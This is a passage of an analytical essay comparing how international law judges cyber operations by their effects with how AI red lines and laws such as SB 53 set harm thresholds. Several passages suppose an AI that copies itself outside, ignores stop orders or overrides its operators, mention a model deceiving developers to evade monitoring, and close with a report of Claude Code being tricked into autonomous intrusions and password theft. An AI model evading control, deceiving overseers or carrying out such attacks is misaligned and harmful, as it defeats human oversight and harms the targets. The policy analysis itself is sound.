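In December 2023 Ukraine's military intelligence announced that it had broken into Russia's tax system and destroyed the entire database. Dawn's *Cyber operations and international law* (2025) explains that this would have violated the law of war if civilian data is an "object", because the law forbids attacks on civilian objects. If data is not an object, and nothing physical was damaged, the rules on attacks did not apply. People who want to protect data point out that the law already protects a paper tax file, and that it would be strange if the file lost that protection when a clerk scanned it and threw away the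 original. Ukraine has recently endorsed the physical-damage view, together with the addition about replacement parts. On that view its operation was probably not an attack, unless the Russians had to replace hardware.

Liivoja's explanation for the deadlock is relevant to any rule that avoids mentioning technology. The definition of "attack" comes from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and does not depend on any particular weapon, so it could cover new ones. But digital data later became extremely valuable, which the drafters could hardly have predicted, and the definition left unclear how to treat the destruction of this new kind of thing. An AI red line based on harm would have the same problem if its drafters listed only the harms they already knew.

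### Economic damage

France has gone furthest on economic harm. In 2019 it said that a cyberattack could be an armed attack if it caused "substantial loss of life or significant physical or economic damage". Schmitt, writing for the Lieber Institute, calls France the first state to say unequivocally that an armed attack need not involve physical damage or injury. "Unequivocally" may be a little strong, because France's example was an operation likely to paralyse whole sectors of the country's activity "and to cause many victims".

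Norway counts economic harm towards the lower threshold, use of force. Its examples of operations that may qualify include sabotaging a country's banks by computer and destabilising a country through economic harm on a wide scale. The Netherlands was more cautious in 2019. It could not rule out that an operation with a "very serious financial or economic impact" might be a use of force, but it saw "no international consensus" on whether an operation with dire consequences but no physical harm could be an armed attack. Finland left open in 2020 whether the collapse of a country's financial system should count as an armed attack, saying that the question "merits further consideration". It added that the Charter's purpose is to keep armed conflict from escalating, which is a reason to be slow to widen the right of self-defence.

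Economic harm is difficult for the effects approach because states may lawfully inflict so much of it, as with the export stop in Brandt's comparison. Suppose a country's banks close for a week, either because a foreign government froze their reserves or because it scrambled their ledgers. The losses could be identical, but France and Norway would presumably call only the scrambling a use of force. If so, they must be relying on something other than the losses, such as the break-in or the sabotage.

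### Disruption of government

In 2022, Poland listed three examples of a possible use of force. Two involve physical damage: permanent and significant damage to a power plant, and a hijacked aircraft or ship that causes a serious accident. The third is the deactivation of a missile defence system, where nobody is hurt and nothing breaks, but the state loses a means of protecting itself. The African Union gives the same example, without the requirement of permanence that it applies to civilian infrastructure. France similarly says that penetrating military systems to compromise its defences could be a use of force. Governments seem readier to count this kind of non-physical harm as a use of force than to count lost trade, perhaps because the target is military.

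The position on civilian government is less developed. Norway's wording about "severe disruption to the functioning of the State" could cover it, and Australia says in its 2020 statement that damage to a state's "functioning" is relevant. In their 2024 joint declaration, EU governments described malicious cyber behaviour, including ransomware, as a major threat to the functioning of European societies and economies, according to CDE Almería's *Council approves declaration on a common understanding of application of international law*. That description does not classify the behaviour as force, however, and the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, said at the UN that the declaration covers a "non-exhaustive" set of legal elements.

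States usually place interference with political choices under a different rule, which prohibits coercing another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. ComplexDiscovery reports that NATO allies repeatedly cite election tampering as an example of this prohibited intervention. Intervention requires coercion but no particular amount of damage, and the African Union considers even a failed attempt unlawful.

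The African Union sets no minimum of harm for violations of sovereignty. It regards any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory as unlawful, because it thinks a harm threshold would favour the states with the most technical power. Other governments are less sure. At discussions in 2022, summarised in the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2023), some participants thought that malicious remote access was enough to violate sovereignty, while others considered mere access to data too low a threshold.

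The African position therefore combines a consequence-based rule on force with a conduct-based rule on sovereignty, which prohibits intrusion even when it does no harm.

### Governments that doubt the comparison

China objects to emphasising force at all. According to EU Cyber Direct, Chinese delegations have repeatedly warned that doing so takes cyber conflict for granted, which helps to legitimise it and could turn cyberspace into a "new battlefield". China is also sceptical of regional common understandings and wants states to work towards a "universally-accepted consensus". The first objection has some merit, because a government that announces which power cuts it considers armed attacks also announces when it might go to war. The objection would be much weaker against an AI red line whose breach led to an inspection or a suspension.

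Brazil, whose doubt is narrower, accepts that a cyber operation may be a use of force if its impact resembles that of a kinetic attack, but in 2021 it urged caution about such analogies. It thinks a cyber operation would often be hard to match to any of the acts listed in the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, such as invasion, bombardment and blockade. It would prefer states to update the list together, starting with the points they already agree on. Austria, by contrast, said in 2024 that it saw no need for a new binding instrument on cyber activities (CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*), and no NATO ally has called for a new treaty regime.

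For now, the law is changing through national statements, such as those Belgium published in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026. A third Tallinn Manual was planned for 2027. Schmitt wrote in 2022 that officials in many states privately shared his impression that, for self-defence, the severity of a harm matters more than its kind. If so, the public statements understate how far opinion has moved. But nobody can check the views of unnamed officials, and a government may go further in private than it would in print.

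People drafting AI red lines can't rely on this slow process, because they have no equivalent of Article 2(4) to reinterpret. They would have to do what Brazil suggests and agree on a list of harms.

### Six subjects for AI red lines

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* report some progress towards such a list. They held six workshops in five countries within six months and say the same six subjects came up at every one, which they call "potential convergence on what counts as unacceptable".

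The convergence is probably real but a little less impressive than it sounds, because the campaign's organisers ran the process. One of the six was a London session in December 2025 with 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) groups the ideas from that session under seven headings, including two that are not among the six: AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. The specific red lines had notable support in the discussion groups but not full consensus.

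The table sorts the six subjects by whether their harm has a physical yardstick of the kind that governments accept for cyber operations.

| Subject | Main harm | Accepted physical yardstick? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear assistance | An attacker kills or injures many people with a weapon that AI helped to make. | Yes |
| Offensive cyber capability | Infrastructure breaks or stops working, or criminals steal passwords and money. | For breakage, yes; for loss of function, disputed; for theft, no |
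| Lethal autonomous weapons | A machine kills people whom no human decided to kill. | Yes for the deaths, but they do not show whether a human was in control |
| Children's safety | Children harm themselves, suffer sexual exploitation or develop poorly. | For self-harm, yes; for the rest, mostly no |
| Mass manipulation | AI systems steer the beliefs of large populations. | No |
| Loss of control | People can no longer correct or stop an AI system. | No |

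The effects test transfers best to weapons of mass destruction, since everyone counts death and injury as harm. States wanted to ban biological and chemical weapons because of the physical harm they cause, but the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions apply well before that harm occurs, forbidding states to develop or keep the weapons at all. Several participants in London wanted to extend those treaties to AI instead of negotiating new ones. The Global Call's example would similarly prohibit the deployment of AI systems that "facilitate the development" of such weapons.

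A red line on offensive cyber capability raises the same dispute about whether loss of function counts as harm. The Global Call would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents capable of "disrupting critical infrastructure", which is closer to the Irish and Norwegian view than to the American one. But the proposal also covers tools that let novices trick large numbers of people into giving up their passwords, and systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Bombs have no comparable effects, and copying passwords is closer to espionage than to an attack.

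Deaths from lethal autonomous weapons are easy to count, but the number cannot show whether anyone crossed the red line, because soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers in war. Two strikes could kill the same people, and only the one without meaningful human control would be a breach. Participants in London also foresaw that an inspector may be unable to tell whether a human officer considered the machine's recommendation or merely "rubber-stamped" it.

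Children's safety covers several kinds of harm. If a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide, the harm is a death, and any dispute will be about what caused it. Sexual abuse images don't require a measure of harm, because a rule can forbid an AI system to generate them regardless of the effects. Stunted social or educational development is much harder to assess because it builds up over years and varies from child to child. The Global Call warns that harms in this area "may not be immediately visible".

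### Manipulation and loss of control

The London participants could not agree on what would count as "material" manipulation, or on how to prove that an AI system had caused a psychological harm. The effects differ between people and often appear late. Several participants feared that governments might never act if they waited for the "quantifiable evidence" that the industry asks for. One proposed red line would bar a system from public release if it could shift beliefs, or make users romantically attached to it, at a scale that "threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of users". To apply it, a regulator would have to decide how much autonomy a person loses when a system changes their beliefs.

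Better measurement would not remove the difficulty, because persuasion, like economic pressure, can have the same effect whether or not it is acceptable. A vaccination campaign, an election campaign and a deceptive chatbot might each change a million minds, and hardly anyone wants to ban the first two. The participants seem to have recognised this, since they identified "secret loyalty", in which a system covertly serves its provider or deployer instead of its user, as a key feature of unacceptable persuasion. Secret loyalty is a property of the system's design, and a chatbot could have it without ever persuading anyone. The cyber debate does not help here, because the Tallinn experts excluded purely psychological campaigns from the use of force.

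Loss of control fits the test badly for another reason. It might lead to the worst of the six harms, but there may be no harm at all when people first lose control. An AI system that had copied itself to outside servers and ignored its operators might do nothing destructive for months. Participants at the Estonian workshops discussed a smaller version of this problem and were unsure whether malware that an intruder has installed but not activated violates sovereignty. The victim can usually still remove such malware later, but if people had lost control of a powerful AI system, those meant to enforce the red line might no longer be able to.

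The proposals on this subject therefore hardly mention harm. The Global Call suggests prohibiting the development of systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control. Participants in London discussed a ban on systems that update their own weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, without human involvement. In September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. The London participants admitted that such limits are hard to place, because developers already use AI to train and improve other AI systems, and any cutoff on that continuum will look arbitrary. But waiting for damage is worse. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) found that national prohibitions mostly concern what people do with a system, "so enforcement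 waits on harm".

### A reply for the effects approach

A defender of the effects approach can answer that it need not be limited to physical damage. Cyber lawyers have to interpret the word "force" in Article 2(4), but a new agreement could name any effects that its parties wanted to prevent. Poland and the African Union already include a disabled missile defence system among the effects that can amount to force, which treats the loss of a means of protection as a harm in itself. Loss of control over an AI system is a similar loss. Drafters could define it by an observable event, such as a system still running an hour after its operator ordered it to stop. They could also borrow the "reasonably likely" wording from cyber law, so that a regulator could act before the event.

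For manipulation, the defender could point to uplift studies, which the London participants recommended. In these studies, researchers compare what people achieve alone, what they achieve with AI help, and what the AI achieves by itself. For persuasion, they might measure how far each changes a test audience's views. States could then set the line at some margin above a skilled human persuader, which would fit the Global Call's example of systems whose persuasive ability "demonstrably" exceeds that of human experts.

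This reply is fairly convincing for loss of control. A failed stop order is clear and checkable, and easier to agree on than whether a power cut resembles an air raid. But governments would not want to discover the problem when a powerful system first fails, so a regulator would have to test beforehand whether the system would obey. The regulator would then rely mostly on the "reasonably likely" clause, and the line would be close to a capability-based one.

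The reply is weaker for manipulation. An uplift study measures what a system can do to a test audience, which is a capability, and a large change of opinion may still result from good arguments. The effects approach can handle manipulation that ends in suicide or violence, because every government already counts those harms, but it has no good way to classify a system that quietly changes how a country votes.

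## How much harm is enough

Drafters who agree that a kind of harm counts must still decide how much of it crosses the line. Governments have never put a figure on this for cyber operations. In a statement reproduced by CCDCOE, Finland says a cyberattack must obviously cause death, injury or substantial material damage to justify self-defence, but that it is "impossible to set a precise quantitative threshold". Canada and Germany say they will decide case by case. Several AI laws and company frameworks contain figures, such as 50 people or $1 billion, but hardly any use them to define a breach.

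### The gap between force and armed attack

Most states, including Ireland and France, hold that some cyber operations are uses of force but not armed attacks, and that the victim may not respond to these with force. France adds that a use of force is especially likely to fall short of an armed attack if its effects are "limited or reversible". Even if Adams is right to call the 36-hour power cut a use of force, it would probably fall short of an armed attack, because engineers restored the supply and nothing broke.

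A government that wants to hurt a rival without being bombed in return can keep each operation small and reversible, so that the rival can lawfully respond only with steps short of force. The victim has an incentive to exaggerate the harm, since its right to use force depends on how grave the harm was.

The United States avoids this problem by denying that the gap exists. Harold Koh said in 2012 that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force. William Taft, an earlier legal adviser to the State Department, had given the main reason in 2004, which was that aggressors would launch a string of small attacks if victims could not answer them with force. The American view still requires a response to be proportionate, so a single shot across a border would not justify an invasion.

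If every use of force permits a forcible response, a government that calls a power cut a use of force accepts that any state may respond to one with force. This may be one reason the United States has kept its definition close to physical harm. Ireland and Norway can count loss of function as force at less risk, because on their view most such operations would not entitle a state to respond with force. Schmitt, writing for the Lieber Institute, finds the American position "less supportable", and the Nicaragua judgment contradicts it. Taft's worry about strings of small attacks is still reasonable.

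A regulator whose only penalty was to shut a model down would be in a similar position to the United States. It would hesitate to find any breach, and developers would learn that small incidents have no consequences.

### Adding small operations together

States that accept the gap can answer Taft with the doctrine of accumulation of events. It lets a victim treat a series of operations, each too small to be an armed attack, as one armed attack if they are related and their combined effects are grave enough.

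The International Court of Justice has left open whether several smaller incidents can together count as an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the court considered whether some cross-border incursions amounted to an armed attack "singly or collectively", but had too little information to decide. In its 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, it found that the incidents the United States complained of were not an armed attack "even taken cumulatively". That wording suggests the court had not ruled out adding incidents together.

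The Tallinn experts agreed that several cyber operations can be counted together as one armed attack on three conditions: the same attacker, or attackers acting in concert, carried them out; they are related; and their combined scale and effects reach those of an armed attack. France (2019) and Singapore (2021) have taken similar positions, and both require a single actor or several acting in concert. NATO's leaders agreed in 2021 that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might in certain circumstances amount to an armed attack. But most governments have not taken a position, and in 2022 Schmitt still listed the question as unsettled for both conventional and cyber attacks.

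The link matters because without it a state could add up years of unrelated grievances to justify going to war. Nobody has settled how close together the operations must be. The longer the series lasts, the more a forcible response looks like punishment for past wrongs, which the law does not permit, rather than defence.

Counting small operations together narrows the range of harm that the gap leaves open to attackers. A hostile government can still keep each operation small, but it can't repeat them indefinitely without crossing the threshold, and it doesn't know which operation will cross it.

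### Figures in two American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses of over $1 billion (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, from AGORA, a database of AI laws).

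The harm must also arise from a "single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

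The definition therefore requires both a certain amount of harm and a certain type of conduct. A model that caused $2 billion of damage by giving an engineer honest but bad advice would not meet it.

Causing a catastrophe is not in itself a breach of SB 53. The act requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to publish a required document, report an incident, make truthful statements about the risks or follow the company's own framework. If a developer met all these requirements and its model still contributed to 60 deaths, it would not have breached the act. It would have to report the deaths within 15 days, and it might be liable under other laws.

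Developers must report some incidents at much lower levels of harm. One injury is enough if it results from a loss of control over the model or from unauthorised access to its weights. Even if nobody is hurt, they must also report a model that deceives them to get round their monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

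New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a higher threshold and a stricter rule. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the American law firm DWT, reports that the original threshold for "critical harm" was 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. The legislature's text also forbade large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which made it close to a true red line with a numerical threshold.

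Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the earlier text, including the ban on deployment, and copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its figures and single-incident rule. New York is stricter than California mainly in its 72-hour reporting deadline and its maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations.

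An earlier draft of California's SB 53 allowed for some accumulation of harm. It covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A California Assembly committee analysis confirms that the draft set the threshold for harm to people at more than 100. The final act is stricter in lowering that threshold to more than 50, but it omits "scheme, or course of conduct", so a long series of smaller harms can more easily fall outside it.

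### Company frameworks and the EU's list

OpenAI uses two sets of figures. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for managing the most serious dangers, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, uses the figures from SB 53 for deaths and property losses.

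The money thresholds in the two documents differ by a factor of at least 200. OpenAI says its framework may define catastrophic risk differently, partly because its practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires. On this point, though, its voluntary definition is less demanding, because it sets the higher threshold. OpenAI adds that its safeguards also cover many harms below that threshold.

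Neither set of figures directly determines what happens to a model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the *Preparedness Framework*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That threshold is based on capability, and crossing it led to stronger safeguards, not a ban. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The "severe harm" figures may therefore change.

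Meta called its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 "outcomes-led". The company starts with catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill, and works out how a model might lead to each one. If a model would make one of these outcomes possible and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough, the company promises to stop developing it. The framework describes the outcomes but does not specify a number of deaths or dollars.

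The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also defines a "serious incident" by the kind of harm it causes. The incident must directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death or breach of those rules is enough, but the reader has to decide what counts as "serious" for the other harms.

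| Instrument | Threshold | What the threshold does |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident | Defines a risk that developers must manage, and an incident they must report if it happens |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same | The same, with a shorter deadline for reports |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Defines the risks that the company gives most attention |
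| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident | Defines risks that the company manages to comply with the law |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Listed catastrophic outcomes, without amounts | Commits the company to stop development if it cannot reduce the risk |
| EU AI Act | Listed kinds of harm, mostly without amounts | Defines incidents that providers must report |

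None of the six treats the harm itself as the breach. This seriously limits their use as models for red lines, because legislators and companies can accept a figure more easily when a developer that reaches it only has to do some paperwork. New York dropped its ban on deployment and kept a figure, which suggests that the ban was harder to accept.

### Figures applied to forecasts

A threshold of 50 people is precise when someone counts victims after a disaster, but both state laws also apply it to risks, which a developer has to estimate in advance. Neither law defines a "material" risk, so a company that thinks its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths cannot tell from either law whether that is a material risk of more than 50.

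Engineers in older industries have methods for such estimates. In the United States, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a nuclear accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method is hard to apply to AI because it assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, whereas a general-purpose model operates in settings nobody has specified in advance. The paper also finds that SB 53, the EU AI Act and the companies' Seoul commitments all recommend risk assessments but largely leave the method undefined, and that experts do not agree on the best one.

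In practice, applying a numerical threshold still requires judgement. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it decides whether a model has reached a threshold by a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, which is similar to weighing the Tallinn factors. The company has at least adopted something like Schmitt's 1999 default for doubtful cases, sometimes treating a model as over a capability threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

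### Four hundred outages

Suppose 400 companies each use a copy of the same AI model to run their computer networks. On each of 400 consecutive days, one copy overrides its human operators and shuts a network down for several hours. Nobody is hurt, but each outage costs $4 million, for a total of $1.6 billion. Every incident involves the conduct required by the California and New York definitions, because the copy escaped its users' control. Assume for now that the whole $4 million counts as loss of property.

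Under the single-incident rule, losses from separate outages are not added together, so the largest harm is $4 million, or 0.4 per cent of the threshold. The result might change if all 400 networks failed within an hour of a faulty update, because a lawyer could then reasonably call the failures one incident. Neither state's law defines "incident", so the same total loss could fall above or below the threshold depending on how it was spread over time.

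Under accumulation, the total passes $1 billion with the 251st outage, if the outages can be counted together. The cyber rule allows this when the incidents come from one attacker or several acting in concert. The 400 copies have the same weights, but they work for different customers and have no common plan, so on a strict reading their outages would be counted separately. Drafters would have to choose another link. If they chose a shared flaw, investigators might find that one fault in the model's training caused 240 outages and an unrelated fault caused the other 160. Those groups would cost $960 million and $640 million, both below the threshold.

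A shared model seems the better link between the outages, at least while the developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer can then correct or withdraw every copy at once, and it is the only party that could have stopped the series after the tenth outage. The argument is weaker if the developer has published the weights, because it cannot recall the copies.

Adams and Brandt would disagree again under an unquantified test. Adams would point to the total and to the model's repeated disobedience. Brandt would answer that each outage was a passing inconvenience and that the companies could have stopped using the model.

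| Rule | Amount compared with $1 billion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single incident | $4 million, 400 times | Not crossed |
| Accumulation, linked by model | $1.6 billion | Crossed at the 251st outage |
| Accumulation, linked by flaw | $960 million and $640 million | Not crossed |
| Unquantified severity | None | Adams: crossed. Brandt: not crossed |

If the EU's reporting rule applied to this model, it might be triggered earliest, because a provider could well regard a $4 million loss as serious harm to property on the first day. The incident would be less likely to qualify under the item on critical infrastructure, since a network that recovers after a few hours has not suffered an "irreversible" disruption.

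A rule that adds up harms also needs limits, or it would penalise models for having many users. If 300 million people used a model and its small mistakes cost each of them $4 a year, the total would be $1.2 billion, but it would be unreasonable to call that a catastrophe. The rule could avoid this by counting only incidents above a minimum size, such as $1 million, within a fixed period, such as a year. The outages would still cross the line, because 365 of them cost $1.46 billion.

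### What a number gains and loses

A published figure lets a developer, its insurer and a foreign government all read the same threshold before a release. They don't have to guess how other governments will react, as they would under the Tallinn factors. A figure also makes it easier to judge an incident afterwards, at least when the harm is far from the threshold. If 600 people have died in one incident, for example, nobody needs to weigh immediacy against directness.

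Harm figures probably also go out of date more slowly than technical ones. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definition of a frontier model, which depends on training computation, but not of its harm figures. Inflation will slowly lower the real value of $1 billion, but it won't affect a threshold counted in deaths.

The obvious drawback of a numerical threshold is that it excludes harm just below it. An incident that kills exactly 50 people does not meet a threshold of "more than 50". For states, this recreates the gap between a use of force and an armed attack, since a hostile government can plan an operation to cause $900 million in damage and stay under a $1 billion threshold. Developers seldom choose how much harm their models will do, so deliberately staying below the threshold is less of a concern for them. It is more likely that a company will design its safeguards around a billion-dollar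 disaster and neglect one that costs $300 million.

Thresholds set in money also lead to disputes about valuation. Both state laws count intangible property and exclude falls in share value, but they do not make clear whether lost sales are a loss of property. In the outage example, if only half of each $4 million were damage to equipment and data, the property losses would total $800 million, which is below the threshold even when the outages are added together. Accountants can argue over such questions for years, and the usual figure for losses from the 2017 NotPetya malware, about $10 billion, is only an estimate.

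An international red line set in dollars would also protect poor countries less. The same blackout costs far less where wages and prices are low, so a poor country would have to suffer much more before the damage crossed the line. This problem matters less within one American state.

Drafters could avoid part of this problem by measuring loss of function directly, for example in person-hours without electricity. The power cut that Adams and Brandt disagreed about left 800,000 people without electricity for 36 hours, or 28.8 million person-hours. Grid operators can calculate that figure from their records, and an hour without power counts the same in Lagos as in Los Angeles. Governments would still have to agree on how many person-hours are too many, but they could do so before an incident, when none of them knows whether it will be the victim or the host of the developer responsible.

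## Linking the harm to the act that caused it

An effects test that counts deaths or person-hours needs a rule for which harms to count as caused by the act, because harm spreads through power lines, supply chains and other people's decisions. Deciding where to stop counting is difficult even when it is known who carried out the operation and how to prove it.

### Factual and legal causation

Lawyers distinguish factual from legal causation. An act is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened "but for" the act. It is also a legal cause if the link is close and foreseeable enough to justify holding someone responsible. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, applied this distinction to AI-enabled cyber operations in 2026. Marques notes that Article 2(4) does not mention causation but presupposes some connection between what a state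 did and the harm that followed.

On its own, the but-for test counts too many things as causes. A fire would not have happened without the arsonist, but it also would not have happened without the builder who put up the house. The test also sometimes misses real causes. If two intruders independently shut down the same power station at the same moment, the blackout would have happened even if only one of them had acted, so the test counts neither as a cause. Legal causation excludes remote causes such as the builder, but it does not solve the problem of the two intruders, which has a close parallel in AI.

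### Proximate, direct and foreseeable

Koh (2012), in *International Law in Cyberspace*, said that cyber activities that "proximately result in" death, injury or destruction would likely be a use of force. "Proximate cause" is an old term from the Anglo-American law of accidents and means, roughly, a cause near enough to the harm to carry responsibility for it. Koh did not define it, but his examples suggest that several steps may lie between the act and the harm. He treated plane crashes that result from disabling air-traffic control as a clear case of a use of force. In that example, the intruder's act causes controllers to lose their screens, which leaves pilots without guidance, and some of them then fail to land safely.

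The Tallinn experts used two of their eight factors, directness and immediacy, to assess how closely a harm is linked to an operation. But deaths settle a case before the factors are weighed, so a death at the end of a long causal chain could be decisive without anyone considering either factor. A lawyer would first need another rule for deciding whether that death is a consequence of the operation at all. For armed attacks, the experts count all reasonably foreseeable consequences. If an operation disrupts a water purification plant, for example, they include deaths from drinking the contaminated water.

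Several governments use similar wording. Australia's test of intended or reasonably expected harm covers "direct and indirect" consequences, according to Schmitt and Pakkam. Denmark includes destruction that is a "foreseeable secondary effect", though its statement in CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* is about the meaning of "attack" in the law of war. France lists "actual or intended effects" among its criteria for operations that do no physical damage, so it could count harm that the attacker intended but failed to cause.

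Pobjie also uses the word "proximate", but for a much stricter limit than Koh's. The chapter *Elements of ‘Use of Force’* requires force to be the proximate cause of physical harm, with few or no steps between them. This would exclude cyber operations against financial markets or the electricity grid, even though Pobjie accepts that cutting a hospital's power can injure people.

Pobjie counts the causal steps between an act and its harm but disregards the time between them, because some weapons do their worst damage later. Pobjie gives the example of nuclear weapons and cites Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the 1996 nuclear weapons case. But the cited passage is largely about people who would die because nuclear war had disrupted food production. That chain is at least as long as the one from a power station to a hospital's patients. If those deaths count, it is hard to see why the number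 of steps should exclude the patients.

### The hospital chain

Imagine that a state's intelligence service plants malware in a foreign power station. The station shuts down undamaged, and a nearby hospital loses power. The hospital's backup generator has a blocked fuel filter and does not start, and four patients on ventilators die within the hour.

The malware is a factual cause of all four deaths. The blocked filter is also a factual cause, because the patients would have lived if the generator had started. Lawyers therefore must decide how far legal causation extends.

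| Last effect that counts | Who would stop there | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The power station stops | Pobjie | Too many steps separate the malware from any physical harm. |
| The hospital loses its supply | A lawyer who treats the generator as an independent cause | The hospital was responsible for maintaining its own generator. |
| The patients die | The Tallinn experts on armed attack, and Australia, if the failure was foreseeable | Attackers know that hospitals need power and that backups sometimes fail. |

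Koh's formula could support either of the last two answers. A lawyer who wanted to include the deaths would compare them to the air crashes, while an opponent would reply that backup generators are meant to prevent deaths during a blackout.

Whether the generator's failure was foreseeable depends on how a lawyer describes it. Suppose that backup generators fail to start 2 per cent of the time. An attacker who cuts power to one hospital has a 1-in-50 chance of meeting a dead generator. If the attacker cuts power to 40 hospitals, and the generators fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is

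$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$$

so a failure somewhere is more likely than not, although no particular hospital is likely to have one. The larger the blackout, the less convincingly an attacker can plead surprise.

The reason the generator failed may matter too. Marques argues that only events that could not reasonably be anticipated might break the causal chain. Poor maintenance is common enough to be anticipated. If a technician with a grudge had sabotaged the generator that same evening, many lawyers would say the sabotage broke the chain, even though the patients would still have died.

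Foreseeability seems the better rule here, though it is less predictable, because a strict count of steps would let an attacker kill people by attacking the grid without it counting as a use of force. People drafting an AI red line could settle this chain of events in advance, for instance by counting every death that results from a loss of power during the outage, regardless of who neglected the generator.

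### Harm that nobody intended

An attacker can foresee an effect without intending it. An effects test could consider intention in two ways. It could count intended harm that never happened, as in the French wording, or it could excuse harm that the attacker didn't intend. The first has some precedent. Pobjie mentions the failed plot to assassinate former US president George Bush in Kuwait in 1993, which the United States treated as an armed attack. Lawyers disagree more about whether a lack of intent excuses harm.

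The case for ignoring intention starts from the general law on state responsibility. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, the UN's International Law Commission holds that only a state's act matters unless the rule it breaks requires a particular state of mind. The ban on force is not generally thought to require one, so a state can breach it through a programming error. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, similarly argues that a state acting in lawful self-defence uses force unlawfully if its operation spills over onto a third country's networks, even by accident.

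As Marques points out, states accused of using force have often pleaded mistake. If that plea were enough, applying the ban on force would depend on evidence held mostly in the accused state's own files. When an opaque AI system caused the damage, that evidence may not exist.

The Nicaragua judges wrote that coercion is "particularly obvious" in an intervention that uses force, and it is hard to imagine coercing someone by accident. The Australian Army Research Centre acknowledges this argument for considering intent but does not accept it. Koh listed "effects and intent" among the things to evaluate, which is odd for an effects test. In 2021 the United States added that hostile intent may be inferred from the circumstances.

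Pobjie takes a middle position, treating intent as only one of the elements to weigh. Pobjie's example, in the Lieber Institute's *The Meaning of Prohibited “Use of Force” in Article 2(4)*, is a test of a weapon that destroys satellites. China, the United States, India and Russia have all run such tests, which leave dangerous debris in orbit. If the debris later destroyed another country's satellite, the state that ran the test would not have intended this, but it would have known the risk. Pobjie thinks the test could be a use of force if it was particularly reckless and its effects were grave enough.

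The objective view is more persuasive for deciding whether a state broke the rule. Intention matters more for what the victim may do next, because an accident is weak evidence that another attack is coming. Most of the Tallinn experts came close to this position. They considered intention irrelevant to whether an operation is an armed attack, so even a spying operation that unexpectedly wrecks the victim's systems could count as one. But they expected the victim to have trouble showing that it needed to respond with force. An AI red line could similarly require a developer to suspend a model that caused serious harm by accident, but limit criminal penalties to cases of intent or recklessness.

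### A person does harm with a model's help

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group, allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state, had tricked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, into attacking technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes how the agent, with little human supervision, tested the targets for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

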